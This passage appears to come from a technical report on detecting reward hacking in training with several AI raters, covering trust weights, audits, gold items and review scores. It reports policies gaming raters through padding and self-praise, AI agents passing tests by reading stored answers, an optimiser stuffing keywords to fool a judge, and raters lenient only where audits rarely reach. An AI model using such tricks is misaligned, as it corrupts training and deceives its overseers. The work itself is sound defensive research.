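Wang and colleagues' results suggest a milder case. The model trained on the instruction task with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on a strict test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without it. Yet the model trained with the bonus did slightly better on Arena-Hard, a general test graded by an AI judge, scoring 10.5 against 8.5. They suggest that AI graders may give higher scores for some of the patterns that hacked models learn.

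Reviewers' judgments can reflect shared instructions as well as shared tastes. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of frontier models compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger medical judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. It rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalised errors or irrelevant material.

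The same judges reached nearly opposite conclusions with and without a rubric, so a more accurate judge would not have solved the problem. Without the rubric, the judges may have favored short answers, but Mahmoud and colleagues also found more incorrect claims as training went on. At least some reviewers should therefore judge the whole output without the raters' rubric.

Shared blind spots can also cause false alarms, if the reviewers all undervalue something good. Yue and Vance trained models to answer a question or say "I don't know", and found that AI judges from different companies often rejected the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. If a policy began to give more of these answers, the reviewers would report that its outputs were getting worse, and a rater who rightly accepted them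 would appear to have a growing gap.

An average review score can hide this problem. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The model trained with that judge then refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals that it had previously answered correctly. This didn't show in its overall accuracy or refusal rate. Using the majority vote of five judges didn't help much, since the two models trained that way still refused 85% and 95% of these questions. Developers should break down review scores by topic and type of output.

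Choosing reviewers from another company is therefore not enough, as correlated errors in AI juries also suggest. It is better to test candidate reviewers on bad outputs that the raters are known to approve, and measure how many the reviewers also approve. Reviewers who use different evidence are especially valuable, such as those who run the code or look up the citations where the raters only read the text.

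Comparing outputs from different stages of training also helps. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that searched training logs for shortcuts without seeing the unbiased scores. It detected all six cases of exploitation and estimated when each began to within about 20 steps on average. Monitors that read each step's outputs separately missed three of the six, perhaps because an odd phrase or format looks harmless until it appears everywhere.

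### A second run with fixed weights

Even with stable prompts and good reviewers, the review score could be falling for reasons other than the learned weights. The policy might have exploited rater E at any weight. To check whether the learned weights are responsible, the developer can train a second copy of the agent from the same starting point, with the same prompts and raters but fixed trust weights.

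| Review score with learned weights | Review score with fixed weights | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Holds steady | The learned weights cause the decline |
| Falls | Falls equally | The policy exploits the raters with or without learned weights |
| Falls | Falls further | The learned weights slow the decline |

If a full second run is too expensive, the developer can start one from a checkpoint just before the decline. In the example, this means continuing from checkpoint 2 with the weights held at 0.45 for D and 0.55 for E. This tests the effect of later changes in the weights but misses any harm from earlier changes.

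Changing one thing at a time has worked well in related experiments. Yue and Vance edited only the grader's verdicts on the 12 training answers about former states. One model went on to refuse 5% of new questions of that kind when the grader had accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it had rejected them all. This is strong evidence that the verdicts caused the refusals, and the same logic applies to trust weights.

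The outputs could realistically get worse in both runs. A rater who adds one point for padding adds 0.3 to the reward at a weight of 0.3 and 0.85 at a weight of 0.85. Wang and colleagues varied their bonus over a similar range, from 0.3 to 1.0, and found that exploitation spread at nearly the same speed once it had begun. In the instruction task with the format bias, the share of answers using the shortcut took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. If trust weights behave similarly, a lenient rater could do considerable harm without gaining much trust, and freezing the weights would not prevent it.

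Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison, but with weights on criteria instead of raters. They tried POW3R, a method that continually shifts weight toward the criteria on which the current answers differ most. Late in training, Sonnet's average score was 27.0% with these changing weights and 28.2% with fixed ones. The researchers suggest that the changing weights put more pressure on the criteria that the policy was learning to game.

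However, a difference of 1.2 points between two single runs is weak evidence. Yang and colleagues ran another medical experiment twice with a smaller model and identical settings, and the scores were 26.2% and 23.1%. A second pair of identical runs scored 25.1% and 25.9%. The standard deviation between identical runs, estimated from these two pairs, is about 1.6 points. Detecting a true difference of 2 points 80% of the time would then take about ten runs with learned weights and ten with fixed weights. Two or three of each would probably be enough to detect a fall as large as the 22 points in the science run.

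## Raters and policies that adapt to the tests

The three signs are easiest to trust when neither people nor policies adapt to them. But a rater may work out which items are checks, a policy may drift toward faults that the checks rarely cover, and a developer may adjust the trust rule until a warning goes away.

### A limit on how much a rater can lie

ESA cuts a rater's weight according to the distance between the rater's score and an audit. In the most encouraging result on adaptation, Ghasemi and Crowley prove that under ESA, a rater who keeps an average bias above $2\sigma$ loses influence exponentially fast, where $\sigma$ is the average size of the audits' errors.

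The argument is short. Let $y$ be the rater's score, $R^*$ the truth and $z$ the audit result. By the triangle inequality,

$$|y-z|\ \ge\ |y-R^*|-|z-R^*|$$

Averaged over many audits, the left side is the rater's audit loss, and the right side is the rater's average bias $\delta$ minus $\sigma$. A rater who always reports the exact truth has an average loss of $\sigma$. A biased rater can do at least as well only if $\delta-\sigma\le\sigma$, or $\delta\le2\sigma$.

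Ghasemi and Crowley also simulated raters who adjusted their bias to maximise their trust weight, and these raters reduced their bias to almost zero. But a rater who also wants to change what the agent learns has a reason to keep lying wherever an audit is unlikely.

The theorem requires unbiased audits, because $\sigma$ includes their constant errors as well as their noise. If audits overrate legal answers by three points, the limit for those answers is at least six points, which rules out very little.

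Even audits that are right on average can favour a lenient rater. Suppose an audit is one point too high four times out of five and four points too low the fifth time, so its errors average zero. A truthful rater then has an average loss of 1.6, and a rater who adds one point to everything has a loss of 1.0. After ten audits at $\eta=0.5$, the lenient rater would typically have about 20 times the weight, because absolute errors favour scores near the audits' median, which here is a point too high. With squared errors, the truthful rater would have the lower loss, 4 against 5. If the audits' errors are symmetric and unrelated to the rater's, any constant bias lowers the rater's weight.

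A rater can be off by the full $2\sigma$ without being caught only if their errors point in the same direction as the audit's. This is a realistic risk when the rater and the auditor are versions of the same AI model.

### Raters who are lenient only where it matters

Because $\delta$ is an average over all outputs, it can be small for a rater who is badly wrong about a few of them. Suppose 5% of outputs are critical, such as answers about drug doses. Rater G overrates critical outputs by eight points and is exactly right about the rest. Rater H is honest but off by one point on everything, in a random direction. In 20 audits that include one critical output, G's errors add up to 8 points and H's to 20. At $\eta=0.5$, G gets about 400 times H's weight and almost entirely determines the reward for critical outputs.

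AI raters can be lenient in particular contexts without acting strategically. Gupta and colleagues found that AI judges grew more lenient when their instructions mentioned consequences for the model under evaluation. This shift appeared in 58 of 72 test combinations. In the combinations where judges became more lenient toward incorrect responses, the share they flagged as unsafe fell by about 17% on average. A gold test without such wording would miss this leniency, so gold items and live items should have the same instructions.

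In *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, Ghasemi and Crowley replace the single trust weight with one that depends on the situation. If a list of numbers $x$ describes the situation, the trust in rater $m$ is

$$\hat w_m(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_m\cdot x}}$$

The agent learns a separate $\theta_m$ for each rater and updates it only after an audit. If the rater's score was close to the audit result, the update raises trust in that rater for similar situations. Otherwise, the update lowers that trust. In every round, audited or not, the agent estimates the value of its actions from all the scores, weighted by trust. A rater who is reliable on general questions but lenient on medical ones might have a trust of 0.88 on the former and 0.12 on the latter. The agent can learn this difference only if $x$ contains information that distinguishes the two kinds of question.

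Ghasemi and Crowley tested the method on the panel described earlier, in which 80% of the raters were biased. The contextual agent's total loss levelled off near 100, and the honest raters received most of the weight. The weights of the three raters who sometimes lied rose and fell with the situation, as they should.

It is less clear how much of this success came from the trust model. Ghasemi and Crowley planned a comparison with an agent that learned from the audits alone, but they don't say how that agent did when they discuss the results.

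The published update rule also has a weakness with lenient raters. An audit returns 1 if the action the agent chose was good. Yes-men rate everything about 1, so they agree with every audit of a good action. If the agent chooses well 90% of the time, yes-men pass about 90% of their audits. The guarantee assumes that an audit is right more often than not about whether a rater deserves trust. That assumption fails for yes-men once the agent chooses well more than half the time.

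The simulated yes-men lost their influence anyway, perhaps because the agent's early mistakes exposed them. Audits that include known-bad outputs, as a balanced gold set does, would not depend on such mistakes.

Their analysis also gives a reason to be cautious about trusting raters. Trusting a biased rater distorts the estimates however much data arrives, while distrusting an honest one only wastes data. If the agent ignores half of the usable feedback, its estimates become about 41% less precise, and more feedback can make up for that.

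### How often audits reach a rare context

Contextual trust needs audits from the contexts where raters might be lenient. If the agent audits a random share $p$ of rounds and critical contexts make up a share $\mu$ of them, the average wait between informative audits is

$$\frac{1}{p\,\mu}\ \text{rounds}$$

If 1% of rounds are audited and 5% of them are critical, an informative audit occurs once every 2,000 rounds on average. The chance that none occurs in a given stretch of 2,000 rounds is 37%, and it takes about 6,000 rounds to have a 95% chance of at least one. Meanwhile, the policy keeps training on the lenient scores.

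One audit is rarely enough. Telling raters A and B apart took 29 known-bad items. At this rate, collecting 29 critical audits would take about 58,000 rounds. If only one in ten critical outputs was bad, collecting 29 bad ones would take about 580,000 rounds.

In Ghasemi and Crowley's simulation, the trust model failed to settle when the agent audited less than about 1% of rounds, and auditing more than about 5% added little. They conclude that auditing one interaction in 20 is enough. But their contextual liars lied in half of situations, so auditing 5% of rounds gave an informative audit every 40 rounds on average. If the critical contexts made up only 5% of rounds, random audits would have to cover half of the rounds to be informative as often.

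Aiming audits at critical contexts makes informative audits much more frequent without increasing the total number. An agent that audits 1% of rounds performs ten audits per 1,000 rounds, and random selection puts one of them in a critical context every 2,000 rounds on average. If the developer reserves half of the audits for critical contexts, an informative audit occurs every 200 rounds. Ordinary contexts still get five audits per 1,000 rounds, down from 9.5.

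Accuracy over all audits would then overweight critical contexts. The developer can report each context separately, or weight each audit by the number of rounds it represents, which is 10 for a critical audit and 190 for an ordinary one. Ghasemi and Crowley's guarantee assumes randomly chosen audits, so it doesn't automatically cover this design. The developer should still choose audits at random within each context so that raters can't predict them.

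### Gold items that raters recognise

In both of Ghasemi and Crowley's methods, the agent decides whether to audit an output after the raters have scored it, so they can't save their effort for the audited outputs. Gold items, by contrast, join the queue before anyone scores them, and raters may recognise them.

*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) explains why this is hard to prevent. Correct answers are expensive, so gold sets are small and many workers see the same gold questions. Workers who compare what they have seen can spot the repeats. The researchers simulated this using records from a real job with 230 workers and 13,371 questions, 4.3% of them gold. In the simulation, workers who cooperated and took care only on questions likely to be gold saved about half their time and stayed above the 70% accuracy cutoff.

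Real workers behaved better than the simulation assumed. In a live experiment, workers who saw which questions were gold spent more time on them, but their accuracy on the other questions didn't fall. These workers knew that the people who set the task had marked the gold questions, so they may have been more careful than workers who had found the gold questions themselves.

Trust weights are vulnerable to a rater who earns a high weight on gold items and approves everything else. Suppose such a rater matches A on gold items, approving 84% of the good ones and 16% of the bad ones, and approves every live output. The formula that estimates the share of good live outputs from these rates would give more than 120%. An estimate above 100% is a clear warning, but a rater who inflated approvals only slightly would produce a plausible estimate.

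A larger gold set helps but costs more. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the gold share of one job from 4.4% to 12.4% would have added 54% to its cost. Always showing the least-used gold questions first made no significant difference. They see freshly generated questions that always look different as an ideal solution, but these take careful design.

Raters can also pass gold items without recognising them, by using a clue that happens to match the answer. Naderi and Cutler (2025), in *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, studied workers who compared the quality of two videos, and invited back 26 whose earlier behaviour had looked suspicious. Fifteen passed the ordinary gold items, and also passed when the researchers swapped the two videos or renamed the files. The same 15 failed when the researchers made the worse video's file larger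 than the better one's, apparently because they had been judging by file size.

The workers compared original videos with compressed versions on a scale from −3 to +3. For a level of compression that should be invisible, the average score was −1.60 with no gold items and −1.92 with the original gold items. Screening workers with the original gold items made the result worse, probably because it kept the workers who relied on file size. With gold items that removed the file-size clue, the average was −0.09.

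Text outputs may contain similar clues. If every bad gold item is short or comes from an old version of the policy, a rater can pass by rejecting anything that is short or resembles the old version's outputs, and still approve long, padded outputs. The gold set should therefore include long bad outputs and short good ones.

An AI rater with access to files might find the test answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports that AI agents reviewing contracts passed all 47 test cases after reading stored answers, but only 68.1% without access to them. One case had a faulty answer that no honest analysis would produce, so passing it revealed that the agents had read the answers. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately.

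A developer could do the same with raters by recording five clearly good outputs as bad and leaving them out of the accuracy figures. Even if these outputs were no easier to judge than average, rater A would reject all five only about once in 10,000 attempts. A rater who rejected all five would probably have seen the recorded answers.

Telling raters which items are gold can help them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* found that regular feedback on gold items improved people's accuracy at marking faces in images by about 7%. However, an item can no longer be used to test raters once they have learned from it.

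### Gold items that have already set the weights

A gold set also stops being a test when the developer uses it to set the trust weights, because the weights will fit the quirks of its items as well as the raters' real abilities.

In Wahi's September 2026 report, an automated process repeatedly rewrote an AI judge's instructions so that its scores for code quality would match reference scores. Agreement reached 80% on the 15 code directories used for tuning but was only 51.9% on the full set of 54. Since the full set includes the tuning items, these figures imply agreement of about 41% on the other 39.

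Overfitting may not explain the whole gap. Senior engineers scored 15 directories, apparently the ones used for tuning, and another AI model, calibrated against the engineers, scored the remaining 39. The judge may have been tuned to match the engineers and then tested against a slightly different standard. Fifteen directories is also a very small sample, and another passage in the paper gives the number as ten.

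The remedy is to set the weights with one set of items and check them with another. Naderi and Cutler used one set of their improved gold items to screen workers, rejecting 38.8% of submissions. The workers behind the remaining submissions then passed a hidden second set 97.5% of the time. The screening therefore carried over to new items of the same design, but this result does not show that it would catch workers who used some other clue.

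The checking items also become less reliable if the developer keeps changing the weights in response to them. Wahi limits this by giving the optimisation process only the overall pass rate on the checking items, not the individual failures. In the largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 checking cases, which suggests a real improvement. Most of the other checking sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case could change the pass rate by 12 to 25 points.

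Testing on fresh live outputs helps with both reuse and recognition. Each week, for example, a developer could draw 100 recent outputs at random, establish their true quality and use them to check the current weights. The next week, the developer could add those outputs to the set used to adjust the weights and draw 100 new ones for the check, so that no output is used to check weights it helped to set.

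### When a diagnostic becomes a target

A developer might also make a diagnostic part of the training objective, for example by penalising any change in the trust weights that triggers a warning. The warning was useful because drift tended to cause it. Once warnings are penalised, training favours the easiest way to avoid them, which may leave the drift in place.

Wahi describes a diagnostic in which an AI judge checked whether an agent's reasons for flagging a contract clause matched a human reviewer's. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The optimisation process added a standard introduction full of those words to every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses.

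An early version of the process that tuned the code judge replaced the judge's scoring criteria with a placeholder, and the judge stopped producing usable scores. The software then recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. These constant scores differed from the reference scores by an average of 0.92, compared with 0.96 for the original judge, so the process selected the broken judge. A trust rule that rewarded small errors would have made the same choice, even though a rater who gives everything a 3 has no reliability.

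Diagnostics can still trigger a pause or an investigation. The developer should then look for the cause of the warning, because changing the weights just until the warning stops repeats the same mistake by hand.

### What adaptation does to the three signs

The correlation between trust and average scores is the easiest sign to defeat. Suppose a quarter of all reports are padded, and a rater adds three points to those and takes one point off the rest. The rater's average doesn't change, but padded reports gain four points relative to sound ones. A trust rule that penalizes the correlation could give all its weight to this rater without incurring the penalty. Similarly, subtracting each rater's average score before training removes constant leniency and the correlation but leaves the preference for padding.

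Comparing trust with accuracy on known items can fail completely if the same items set the weights. Under ESA with equal starting weights, the rater with the smallest total audit error always has the highest weight, so comparing the weights with errors in those same audits would never reveal that trust had departed from accuracy, however lenient the trusted raters were elsewhere. The comparison is much more reliable with separate, recent items that raters can't recognise, but it still covers only the contexts those items come from.

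Falling review scores are the hardest sign to manipulate, but the developer's own choices can still weaken it. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and reviewers score 63 outputs from each, with a standard deviation of two points. The checkpoint with the highest review score will look about half a point better than it is, by chance. A second review of new outputs from that checkpoint removes this error. If the developer starts using review scores to adjust the trust weights, the reviewers are no longer independent, and the check needs new reviewers.

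Reviews that track only the average gap are also likely to miss a decline confined to rare contexts. If a rater's gap grows by four points on the critical 5% of outputs, the average gap grows by only 0.2. With the same standard deviation, reviewers would need to score about 1,600 outputs per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. If they reviewed the critical outputs separately, fewer than ten would probably be enough.
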